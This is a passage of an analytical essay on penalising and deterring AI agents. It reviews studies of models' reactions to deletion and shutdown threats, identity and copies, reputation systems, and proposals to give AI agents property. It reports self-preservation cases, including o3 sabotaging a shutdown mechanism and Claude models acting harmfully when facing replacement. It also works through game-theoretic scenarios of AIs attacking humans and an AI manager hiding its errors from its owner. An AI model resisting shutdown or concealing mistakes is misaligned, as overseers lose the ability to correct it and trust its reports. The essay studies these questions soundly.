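No model risked any pain, because choosing 3 only printed a 3. The game therefore measures how a model responds to a sentence about pain. Keeling and colleagues don't offer it as a test of sentience, and warn that models may reproduce signs of feeling from their training text. Other results suggest that wording matters a great deal. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) repeated the game with Google's small open model Gemma 2 9B and included a version that promised pleasure for choosing 2. The model often gave up a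 point for the pleasure when the prompt described it with a number, but seldom when the prompt used a word.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with losses that a model could in principle suffer, including less computing power, restricted abilities, closer oversight, shutdown and deletion. They also offered free time as a reward. They tested eight models on six outcomes. The model made no detectable trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations, and only five showed an orderly change in its choices as the outcome became more severe.

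Threats of deletion had some of the clearest effects. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up a point at the slightest threat of deletion, while the severity of a threatened shutdown or cut in computing power did not affect its choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided deletion only when the threat's severity reached about 5 on the ten-point scale. It would make sense for software to avoid deletion more than shutdown, since someone can restart a program that has been shut down, but most models showed no such consistent pattern.

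A model might avoid deletion only because it couldn't score any more points afterwards. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by adding "This is the FINAL round of the game" to the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost exactly as before. GPT-5 still avoided deletion and shutdown, but its aversion to restricted abilities was no longer statistically significant. The researchers took this as partial evidence that GPT-5 had been protecting its future score. However, the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, and they collected only 10 answers at each level of severity, compared with 50 in the first experiment. With so few answers, the result could easily have lost significance even if GPT-5's aversion hadn't changed.

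The final-round test rules out the goal of scoring more points later in the game. A model that still avoids deletion might care about itself, but it might instead have a wider goal, such as being available to help other users. It might also be imitating fictional characters, who generally don't want to die.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for something like pain in a model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) compared the activity of 25 open models when reading sentences about pain with their activity when reading about fear, anger and other states. They found a pattern, which they call a pain direction, that distinguished pain from the other states. The pattern was stronger when a user mistreated the model than when the user was suffering. On a scale where zero was the average for all the conversations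 tested, gaslighting scored +0.85 for pain. Threats of shutdown scored only +0.23 for pain but +0.70 for fear, roughly as one would expect of a threat not yet carried out.

The researchers then strengthened the pain direction in three Qwen 2.5 models, which they had first trained not to deny having feelings. They based the test on animals that give themselves painkillers. An animal in pain will press a lever for relief and should stop once the pain eases. But the models pressed buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% without the added signal. They did so even when they were offered nothing in return.

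An agent trying to survive has little reason to press a button that deletes its weights and brings no relief. Tagliabue and colleagues think the signal mainly disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm rather than motivating them to escape. A penalty that produced a similar state in an AI agent might make it more dangerous.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) strengthened an internal pain signal in three open models and asked them what had changed. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials, although a simple statistical classifier could distinguish pain from sadness in the models' activity at least 98% of the time. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete the user's photos rather than switch on a desk lamp in at least 80% of trials with the pain signal, but in at most 29% with a sadness signal. A state can therefore change what a model does without appearing in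 what it reports, so an AI agent's answer, whether yes or no, isn't enough to establish whether a penalty bothered it.

### Replacement and retraining

Researchers who test how models respond to replacement have to decide what a model would lose. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained versions of five open models on different answers, in which "I" meant the model's weights, the running instance, the family of related models, the model's goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that contained no wishes, intentions or value judgments. Versions taught that "I" meant the weights, for example, learned that they would end when no copy of their weights existed, but not that this would be bad.

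The researchers then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these things permanently, and said the change would not affect the quality or cost of the work. Models that identified with their weights rejected deleting them 45 percentage points more often than before the training. Models that identified with the running instance rejected its termination 52 points more often. Versions trained to identify with their goals or preferences rejected having those goals or preferences replaced 8 and 24 points more often, respectively. Such a replacement is close to what retraining would do. Most versions became more willing to give up things they didn't identify with.

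Hao and Ho also asked whether the models would let someone shut them down and give their work to a substitute:

| What the model took itself to be | Approved an identical substitute | Approved an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |

Both substitutes could do the work equally well, so concern for the work doesn't explain why the trained models preferred an identical copy. They acted as though they had something of their own to preserve. The models without the added training showed no settled concern for their own survival here. They slightly preferred the unrelated substitute, and fewer than 1% of their answers treated an identical copy as themselves.

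A few statements about identity can change which loss a model resists, so Hao and Ho's results seem to fit imitation at least as well as self-concern. An actor who learns that his character will end when a machine stops will probably object when someone reaches for the switch. On the other hand, people's ideas about what they are also affect what they fear, and someone who expects to live on in heaven may be calmer about dying. The proposals were also hypothetical, and nobody deleted anything when the models agreed to them.

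Training can produce the objections more directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on short dialogues in which the model says that its continued operation matters and that replacing it would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. Another version of the dialogues left out the model's personal stake but still recommended keeping it for the sake of the work. In 36 longer test conversations on the same topics, the models trained on the personal version argued hardest for their own preservation. A model that argues against being replaced may therefore only be repeating a kind of speech it was taught.

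A model that calmly accepts replacement may also have learned to do so. Hao and Ho point out that OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, forbids treating self-preservation as an end in itself. They also cite research in which training models merely to claim that they were conscious changed their preferences about shutdown and deletion.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

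The best test would impose losses that really happen, and then vary what the loss affects. Suppose an AI agent has $1,000 of computing time to find suppliers for a factory. Whenever it skips a required check on a supplier, the researchers take away $100 of that time. They could then change one thing at a time:

| Change to the experiment | If the agent is imitating people | If it is pursuing its assigned goal | If it is concerned for itself |
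|---|---|---|---|
| A dry accounting entry replaces a vivid threat | Responds less | Responds as before | Responds as before |
| The loss comes only after the job is finished | Responds much as before | Stops responding | Still responds |
| An equally good agent will take over the job | Responds much as before | Stops responding | Still responds |
| The loss falls on another agent that the job depends on | Responds less | Still responds | Stops responding |

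Existing studies already include most of what is needed. The final-round prompt in *Beyond Mimicry* is an attempt at the second row, and Hao and Ho's substitutes are close to the third. Researchers could further weaken the influence of language by letting the agent discover the penalty instead of announcing it. Tagliabue and colleagues used a version of this, in which buttons had no descriptions and models could learn what each button did only by pressing it.

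*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models whether a company should replace one AI system with another. Each model answers in three roles: as the current system, as the proposed replacement and as a neutral party. If, for example, a model recommends keeping the current system 70% of the time in all three roles, it is probably biased against unnecessary change. If it recommends keeping the current system 70% of the time in that system's role but only 30% of the time in the replacement's, it is favouring whichever system it has been assigned to be.

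An agent that favours its own side could still be imitating people, who do the same. The strongest evidence that an agent is concerned for itself would be that it consistently gave up progress on its assigned goal, across many kinds of task, to avoid a loss that nobody had described to it in emotional language. Researchers would need to find this behaviour in a model that had not been trained to show it, because such training would give the model a motive to protect itself.

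They would also first have to establish what the agent counts as itself. An agent that identifies with its goal, like some of Hao and Ho's models, would let an equally good substitute take over, and under the third row of the table it would wrongly be classed as having no concern for itself.

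## Copies, backups and the target of a sanction

Anyone who wants to penalise an AI agent has to decide what counts as the agent. After the PocketOS deletion, someone could have closed the session that sent the command, cancelled the Cursor account that ran it, or asked Anthropic to withdraw Claude Opus 4.6. Closing the session would have removed almost nothing, while withdrawing the model would have cut off many customers whose agents had never deleted anything.

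### Four possible targets

The agent that acted could be the weights, a single instance, an agent together with its memory and credentials, or a group of instances working together. They have different things to lose:

| Target | What deletion removes | What suspension removes | What a fine removes | What a backup restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Every instance, if no copy survives | Every instance, until someone runs the model again | Nothing, because a file owns nothing | The whole model, exactly |
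| One instance | Its conversation and unfinished work | Time on its task | At most its computing budget | The conversation, if someone saved it |
| The agent with its memory and credentials | Its notes and its access to accounts | Its access and its business, for a while | Any money it controls | Its notes, but not its money, its cancelled access or other people's trust |
| A group of instances | Little, if one member survives with the shared notes | Little, unless every member stops | The group's shared budget | Any missing members |

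Deleting a model's weights permanently is difficult, although they look like the most serious target because no instance can run without them. A backup undoes the deletion completely, and once a developer has published the weights, nobody can find every copy. Ending one instance is easy, but that instance may have been about to finish anyway.

An agent with a memory and credentials has more to lose, because some of what it has is held outside the operator's computers. Restoring a backup brings back the agent's notes, but not the money it paid in a court fine, a key that a cloud provider cancelled, or the trust of a supplier it cheated. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Joel Leibo and three colleagues choose this kind of agent as the target of a sanction. They define an agent as its interaction history, data and tools plus the code that connects them, and treat the underlying model as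 infrastructure.

Philosophers disagree about where a language model's mind would be, if it had one, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews a similar list of candidates. David Chalmers favours the thread, a conversation that remains one individual even if different models answer different parts of it. Jonathan Birch rejects every candidate and thinks the lasting partner in such a conversation is an illusion. Customers can decide whom to trust without settling this. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that ordinary users may recognise Claude by its behaviour without knowing the difference between a model, a running copy and a conversation. That may be enough for Claude to have a reputation, but a judge who orders a suspension has to specify which account or file to suspend.

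### Thin and thick identity

Finding the right target is harder when many instances share a task. *How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, opens with a story set in 2030. A householder lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a GPT-7 service and a cluster of small Qwen agents and work with the household's Alexa. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door. Some AI entered default passwords, and the home network has since been connecting through nearby networks, including a defence contractor's. Nobody claims the Claude build recorded in the logs, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

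The FBI could ask which person was behind the intrusion. Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI's act and a human principal "thin" identity, and compare it to the rules requiring banks to identify their customers. The link may be hard to establish, because a criminal can hide behind layers of agents far more cheaply than behind layers of companies. But once investigators establish it, victims know whom to sue.

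Arbel and colleagues don't think this is enough. If a Walmart employee murders several people, it would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable. Walmart often couldn't have foreseen the murders, but the employee could have chosen not to commit them. Similarly, a user may choose and instruct an agent carefully and still not foresee what it will do. The law would then need to give the agent itself a reason to behave, which requires what they call "thick" identity. This means identifying a lasting agent with coherent goals, so that the penalty sets back the goals that led to the offence.

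They illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But suppose each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to everything Betty does and transfer her own money to Betty before a court can take it. To deter the twins, a court has to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Their bodies are the same in both cases, and only their goals differ.

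For AI agents, this means a court can't simply count files or running programs. Seventeen copies of Claude might pursue one goal or seventeen, and a group with a single goal might include models from three companies. Two instances can also behave alike for different reasons, and nobody can yet reliably read their goals from the weights. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AIs, partly to avoid answering these questions case by case.

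Some evidence suggests that models respond differently to a threat if copies of them exist. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the prompt added that the computer held the only copy of the model and that it would never run again, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. This roughly fits the objection to AI accountability, since a shutdown is a smaller loss if a copy survives. But the added wording also made the prompt more dramatic, and the models may have been responding to that.

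### The price of a new identity

People can't easily change their fingerprints or replace everyone who knows them, so a bad record tends to follow them. Leibo and colleagues call this "identity friction", and warn that AI agents lack it because a sanctioned agent might clone itself and get new credentials. They compare this to a phoenix company. For example, a builder with $300,000 of debts might dissolve his company and open a new one with the same vans and a different name, leaving his creditors with claims against a company that owns nothing. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical case in which a regulator sanctions "Model A" and the developer changes 1% of its parameters and releases it as "Model A.1".

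Identity friction can be part of the deterrence rule. Let c be everything an agent gives up by dropping its old identity and starting again, including any money it has to leave behind. An agent that faces a penalty larger than c will change its identity instead of paying. It therefore offends when

g > p × min(S, c)

where g, p and S are again the gain, the chance of a penalty and its size. The earlier example involved an agent that could make $10,000 by selling a client's data, with a 10% chance of a $200,000 fine. Suppose it has the $200,000 but can move the money to its new identity.

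| Cost of a new identity (c) | Most the agent can lose | Expected loss | Does it sell the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $500 | $50 | Yes |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| $150,000 | $150,000 | $15,000 | No |
| $300,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | No |

In the first row, the agent can avoid $199,500 of the fine, so the fine deters it no more than a $500 fine would.

Registering a new identity can cost almost nothing. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a system that lets anyone register an AI agent on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and review other people's agents. By 13 May 2026, less than four months after its launch, it had 173,473 registrations on three blockchains. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of these had a valid registration file that listed any service. The median cost of faking or destroying a reputation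 was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

Destroying a reputation was easy because reviewers could enter almost any number as a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would have pulled its average to zero. The system's specification warns against relying on the plain average, but Xiong and colleagues found that the safeguards it recommends didn't yet work. Losing a reputation isn't much of a sanction where anyone can ruin an honest agent's record for a few cents, because the loss may have nothing to do with what the agent did.

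Where reviews are harder to fake, a new identity costs much more than its registration fee. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a market in which customers look at both an agent's score and the length of its record. An agent that starts again under a new identity loses the business its old record would have brought in. Suppose an agent handles $100,000 a month for its clients, keeps $5,000 of that as its fee, and could steal $60,000. Stealing brings in $55,000 more than an honest month. If the agent could steadily rebuild its business over a year, it would lose about half a year's fees, or $30,000, so it steals. It stays honest if rebuilding would take three years, because it would then lose about $90,000.

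Gatta and colleagues find that reputation can discipline an agent but can also make theft more tempting, because clients trust a reputable agent with more money. An agent might also keep its old name after cheating, if one terrible review among thousands of good ones would lose it less business than starting over with no reviews.

### Why newcomers pay

When agents can easily take on new identities, honest agents are worse off too. Friedman and Resnick (1999) modeled this for people on the early internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. Strangers meet in pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Both earn 1 if they cooperate and nothing if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name.

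If nobody can change names, the players can sustain full cooperation by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, one can cheat and then return under a new name as an apparently innocent newcomer. The players could agree to stop cooperating altogether after a single act of cheating, but then one malicious player, or one who hits the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone.

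A better arrangement is to make newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer has to cooperate while established players are allowed to cheat it some of the time, so nobody wants to be a newcomer twice. If a share α of the players leaves each round and new players replace them, the average payoff is

1 − α/(2 − α)

where 1 would be full cooperation. If players stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and the community loses about 5% of what it could have had. If they stay for only four rounds, it loses about 14%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better when there are many players and occasional mistakes. Short-lived AI agents would make this cost higher, and it would fall on new agents that had done nothing wrong.

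An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out honest players who are poor. Friedman and Resnick preferred that an intermediary issue each person one pseudonym per community. The intermediary would know who had received a pseudonym but not which one, so people could stay anonymous but could not start again under a new one.

This works for people because an intermediary can check that it hasn't served the same person before. It is much less clear what one pseudonym per AI agent would mean. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified human principal, so that others can see when fifty glowing reviews all come from one person's agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes giving every agent, including those created by other agents, a permanent identifier with its owner on record.

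To get a new identity, an agent would then have to find another person willing to vouch for it. Leibo and colleagues worry that poor people might sell their credentials to AIs that need them. They also suggest that new agents could inherit the reputation of whoever created them. Either measure would make sanctions harder to escape, but only by relying on thin identity. A person who vouches for an agent has a reason to watch it, but the agent itself has no reason to behave unless it needs her support.

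### Who controls the copies

The calculation of c also assumes that the agent can decide to change its identity. Usually its operator decides, because the agent runs on somebody else's account with credentials it didn't issue. As with HAL's memory units, a copy that the agent can't reach doesn't make it any less vulnerable.

That doesn't help someone trying to enforce a penalty, though. If a marketplace bans a shop's purchasing agent, the shop may register it under another name that afternoon, and the ban will have failed without the agent doing anything. An agent that expects this has little reason to fear the ban, so the marketplace would do better to ban the shop.

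Restoring the agent from a backup may still leave it with functional losses. Suppose the purchasing agent has two years of notes on 300 suppliers and the operator's latest backup is a month old. The restored agent will have no record of the last month's negotiations, and under its new name it won't have the discounts that suppliers gave the old one.

Restoring a backup also affects answerability. If the operator restores a version from before the offence, that version can explain what happened only by reading the logs, as an outsider would. It also won't have learned anything from the episode. An operator who wants an explanation, or wants the agent to do better next time, has a reason to keep the version that did the damage.

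Copying makes correction easier. A developer who corrects a model's weights and replaces the old files corrects every instance that uses them, whereas reforming one thief doesn't change any others. Nobody has to work out which instance misbehaved. Correcting every instance as a punishment would be unfair to those that had done nothing wrong, but it isn't unfair to repair a fault they all share.

A correction may not reach every copy. Developers can't recall weights they have published, and they often keep old versions running alongside new ones. In late November 2026, seven months after an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's database, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page still listed the model as active, with retirement planned no earlier than February 2027. Four newer Opus models were already available, but any improvement in them would help only customers who switched.

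### Retiring a model without deleting it

Developers already retire models, though not as a punishment. When Anthropic retires one, requests to it fail, and customers with active deployments get at least 60 days' notice. But in November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but did not commit to acting on those preferences.

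Retirement is therefore closer to suspension than to deletion, and Anthropic hopes to make past models available again. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired that model on 5 January 2026 but left it available to paying users, and gave it a newsletter in response to its request for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for other models.

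Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models partly for safety reasons. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. The promise reduces what a model stands to lose from being replaced, and so its reason to act harmfully. Using the threat of permanent deletion as a deterrent would require the opposite approach, and Anthropic has in effect given up that threat for these models.

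Keeping the weights can reassure a model only if the weights are what it wants to preserve. Arbel and colleagues make this point about Anthropic's policy, and Hao and Ho's experiments support it, since models resisted losing whatever they had learned to identify with. A model that identified with a single conversation would gain nothing from having its weights kept. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026), Fiora Starlight reports that older Claude models were strongly averse to being retired and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. But Anthropic had said it would partly address the problem through training, which may be enough to explain the change.

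Some users have learned that saving their conversations with a chatbot character doesn't fully back up the character. Leibo and colleagues describe an online community whose members have romantic relationships with chatbot characters that they built up over long conversations. Even if members have saved every word, the text can produce quite a different character on the new model when the company retires the old one. Anthropic may still have the old weights, but restoring the character would require both those weights and the user's saved text.

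### A person with a backup

Dennett's weekly backups can also test whether copying alone would put a person beyond accountability. Suppose an accountant saves a complete copy of herself every Sunday. She steals $80,000 from a client on Wednesday, and on Friday she has herself replaced by Sunday's copy, who has no memory of the theft.

As with Dennett's diver, the backup wouldn't protect her money or her reputation. It is harder to say whether she deserves blame. If she planned the theft before Sunday, the restored woman still has the plan, and it seems reasonable to blame her at least for that. If she stole on impulse, she may now be someone who would have stolen but didn't. Many people would still hold her responsible, especially if she used the backup to avoid answering questions, which is much like destroying evidence.

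Imprisoning one of two copies of a person might not deter her if the copies shared a goal and she would be satisfied as long as either was free. But if each copy cared about her own life, the one in prison would lose as much as any other prisoner.

Even without a backup, she would be much harder to punish if she could leave the clinic with a new face, a new name and nothing to connect her to the theft. When people flee abroad and live under false names, we usually conclude that they have escaped justice, not that they were never accountable. An AI agent that comes back under a new name looks like a fugitive too, provided it still has the same goals and something to lose. The Qwen agents in the defence contractor story don't look like fugitives, because they ended months before the FBI arrived and nothing of them is still at large.

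## Giving an AI agent something to lose

A penalty does little to deter an AI agent that owns nothing and can come back under a new name. Some lawyers and philosophers therefore want to give AI agents property that a court could take away. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) quotes Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh's suggestion that people could sue AI agents directly if the agents had assets in their own names, under their own control and within a court's reach.

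### Where a sanction can land

Mingdong He, in *The Responsibility Anchor* (2026), argues that lawyers have debated who should be liable for AI wrongdoing without checking that liability has anything to land on. If nobody can take anything away from an AI system, calling it responsible is only a declaration. A "responsibility anchor" is a position where a sanction can land and cause a loss to the agent itself. It has four requirements:

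1. Identity: the agent that bears the sanction is the agent that acted, even if time has passed.
2. Stake: the sanction affects something the agent depends on in order to act.
3. Enforceability: somebody can actually impose the sanction.
4. Non-avoidability: the agent can't escape it.

An AI agent's stake is functional, so the agent doesn't have to feel anything. An agent that needs a licence to trade on an exchange has a stake in keeping it, and an auditor could confirm this. Mingdong He would identify the agent by an official register and the unit authorised to operate, rather than by its weights, because anyone can reproduce the weights.

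This test shows whether a loss affects the agent, but not whether the agent would foresee the loss and plan to avoid it, which deterrence requires.

Mingdong He thinks lawmakers could build anchors now from registers, licences and accounts, and should "give the machine a corpus, not a personhood". A system's own stake in continuing to exist could also serve as an anchor, but only in the future.

### Trade as a reason not to fight

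In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go further and propose giving AI systems legal rights. They are thinking of future systems about as capable as people, with goals that partly conflict with their owners'. If an AI shares 40% of its company's goals, the company would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. The law allows this because the AI is the company's property, but an AI that is replaced can't achieve its own goals.

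They model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each player can either attack, which means trying to permanently disable the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own plans.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening the AIs with further punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

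A right not to be deleted might help, but only under some assumptions. In this version, humans can still make AIs work for them. The AIs will obey only if they keep more than the 1,000 they would get from fighting, and humans will prefer this arrangement only if they get more than the 3,000 they would have by ignoring the AIs. If there is 5,000 to share, giving 1,500 to the AIs and 3,500 to humans satisfies both. But if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999, there is too little to share to satisfy both. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that costs them money.

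Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, but not one in which humans and AIs promise not to destroy each other, because the winner of a conflict could destroy the court too. In their model, each enforceable trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

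They leave out discounting, the lower value of gains that are distant or uncertain, and say that including it would generally mean that more trades are needed. But with enough discounting, no number of trades is worth more than a successful attack. If each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total is 3/0.001, or 3,000, however long the two sides hope to continue. Trading is worth more than a successful attack only if that chance is below 0.06%. These numbers are illustrative, and trades worth ten times as much would raise the limit to 0.6%. Still, an AI that expected people to withdraw its rights soon might do better by attacking.

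Even if trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side, a side that expects an attack should attack first. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and think that granting AIs rights would help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

The AIs must also continue to benefit from dealing with people. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour gains by paying an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. AIs that outperform people at everything might still hire them for the same reason. But that reason disappears if the AIs are short of something people need to live, such as energy.

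If AIs had money and business to lose, courts could scale penalties to the seriousness of the offence. They could also bar an AI from certain kinds of deal, as they disbar a dishonest lawyer.

### A company that AIs run

*How to Count AIs*, by Salib, Goldstein and Yonathan Arbel, proposes giving the property instead to a company called an algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". People would own the company and AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and a public register would list its owners.

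One or more AI managers receive a digital master key that lets them spend the company's money. They can issue limited keys to other AIs, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. Anything an AI does with a valid key counts as the company's own act. If a manager gives a broad key to an AI that commits fraud, the company is liable and can't blame a rogue subordinate.

The managers have a reason to be careful, because nearly every goal requires money and computing power, and an A-corp that runs out of both can't run its AIs. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one that has to book a flight to Istanbul and another that has to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the master key, it might let the second look up taxis to the airport but not buy plane tickets. Some managers will trust the wrong AIs, and their companies will tend to go bankrupt. The surviving A-corps should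 be those whose AIs work towards compatible goals. The law could then sanction a thick identity without anyone having to read those goals from the weights.

Competition would favour A-corps that look after their money, but they wouldn't necessarily obey the law. A profitable fraud might help an A-corp survive if courts seldom discovered it.

The owners could also leave the company with very little to lose. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could make exceptions, for example if the owners had given the company too little money or used it to hide fraud. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might also take all the assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest, however, that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to pay its AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of its assets for their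 own goals.

Brensing proposes placing the AI system's company under a holding company that people control. This makes the experiment easier to reverse, but the more freely the holding company can withdraw money, the less the AI system has to lose.

Arbel and colleagues answer the objection that they treat software as human by saying they need only AIs that change their behaviour when incentives change. They have put a simulation online so that sceptics can test this. It is the right thing to test, but experiments with current agents have had mixed results. An A-corp's managers, unlike Anchor in the simulated town, would need goals that a fine could set back.

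### Funds, ships and bonds

Under Roman law, a slave could not own anything, but a master could let a slave manage a fund called a *peculium* and trade with it. The fund still belonged to the master. People who traded with the slave could sue the master, but usually only up to the value of the fund.

Some legal scholars, including Ugo Pagallo, have proposed a "digital peculium" for robots and software agents. For example, a woman might set aside $5,000 for her agent to trade with. If the agent broke its contracts, she could lose the $5,000 but not her house. Sellers would know how much they could recover.

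A Roman slave often had a personal reason to look after the fund a master let them manage, because savings might buy freedom. An AI agent would have a stake in its fund only if it needed the money to achieve its goals. If a master emptied the fund to cheat creditors, Roman law treated the missing money as though it were still there. A digital version of the fund would need a similar rule.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* draws on maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship. A court can arrest the ship and, if the owner doesn't appear and pay, sell it or its cargo. This helps because ships can do great damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Suing a ship doesn't imply that it did anything wrong. The same was true of the wine in the 1828 US case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*.

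Leibo and his co-authors imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its operating money or "arrest" its software. Arresting the software would be less effective than arresting a ship if another copy could carry on. Seizing the money looks more promising, because no owner would replace it and the agent would have to earn more or stop running.

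A bond is money that someone hands over in advance and forfeits for misconduct. Dennett wanted the operators of AI tools to post bonds, but people could also require one for each agent. The agent in the earlier example could make $10,000 by selling a client's data. It would face a 10% chance of a $200,000 penalty, which it could escape by buying a new identity for $500. Only a bond above $99,500 would deter it, or above $19,500 if the chance of a penalty rose to 50%. Changing identity wouldn't recover the bond, because somebody else would already have the money. But that person would need a fair way to decide when to keep it, since a marketplace that kept forfeited bonds would profit from accusing honest agents.

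The Ethereum blockchain already uses forfeitable deposits. Anyone who wants to run the software that helps confirm its transactions must deposit at least 32 ether, the blockchain's currency. The network takes part of the deposit if the software signs contradictory records. This software doesn't plan ahead, so the penalty influences the people who choose and maintain it.

### Whose loss it is

In most of these designs, the law and the AI agent's own goals can give different answers about who has lost something.

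| Design | What is at risk | Who can take it | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property and contract rights | The AI's money and future business | A court | The AI |
| A-corp | The company's assets | A court, or the owners through dividends | The owners, and the AIs if they need the assets |
| Digital peculium | A fund set aside for the agent | Creditors through a court, or the owner | The owner, and the agent if it needs the fund |
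| Arrest, as with a ship | Operating money or software | A court | The owner if there is one, and the agent if it can't replace what it loses |
| Bond | A deposit | Whoever holds it, under agreed rules | Whoever paid it, and the agent if it can't work without one |

A personal shopping agent with access to its user's bank account might buy fake concert tickets to resell. If a court then takes $500 from the account, the user loses the money and the agent can carry on as before.

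A separate budget gives the agent something to lose only if the user doesn't replace what a court takes from it. Suppose the user gives the agent $2,000 to furnish her flat, and the court takes the $500 from that. The agent may no longer be able to buy a sofa. But if the user then adds $500, the agent has lost nothing and she has paid the penalty. A rule against topping up the budget would prevent this, but it would also leave her without a sofa, so she would have a strong reason to get round it. The owner of an A-corp could undo a fine in the same way by putting in more money.

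Mingdong He says that seizing a model, its weights, a chip or a data centre is confiscation and not a sanction, because these are only resources. A budget is a resource too, but the idea of functional dependence suggests that seizing one can be a sanction if the agent depends on it. An agent loses nothing it depends on if the police remove a server and it is running on another one a minute later. But if a court takes money that the agent needs, and nobody replaces it, the agent's own plans suffer.

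Whether taking an agent's money counts as a sanction also depends on why it is taken. A tax could reduce the agent's furniture budget by $500 without penalising anything the agent had done. If a court seizes the budget in response to the agent's conduct, and the loss sets back the agent's goals, the seizure is a sanction. Someone who thinks punishment has to hurt would still call it confiscation rather than punishment.

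### Whether an agent with assets would resist correction

Suppose an AI manager can use $50,000 for its own goals as long as it keeps its position. If stealing $10,000 carries a 30% chance of losing both the position and the $50,000, the expected loss is $15,000, which is more than it would gain, so it doesn't steal. But an agent that has something to lose might protect it from its owner as well as from the courts.

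The manager then discovers that it has been miscalculating customers' refunds. If it tells the owner, there is a 50% chance that the owner will replace it, for an expected loss of $25,000. If it says nothing, there is a 30% chance that the owner will find out and replace it, for an expected loss of $15,000. The money it could lose, which kept it from stealing, now gives it a reason to hide the mistake, so it says nothing.

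The owner could promise to let the AI manager keep the $50,000 if it reports its own errors. This would work for a person, but retraining might remove the goals that the manager wanted the money for. The owner could instead promise to spend the money on those goals after the retraining, but she would then have to keep paying for goals she had just removed, perhaps because she disliked them.

Salib and Goldstein would reply that the systems they worry about already have a reason to resist correction, because it would stop them from achieving their goals. Property makes cooperation more attractive to such systems. The reply is much weaker for an agent that books flights and doesn't mind being replaced. Giving that agent savings could create a motive to resist correction, which is close to Kolt's worry about agents that value money and freedom.

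Arbel and colleagues hope that A-corps will make AIs less concerned about the shutdown of any one instance, because the company's property and contracts last as long as the company does. They accept that some instances may still care about their own survival. The AIs might also resist the closure of the company, which a court might order after a serious crime.

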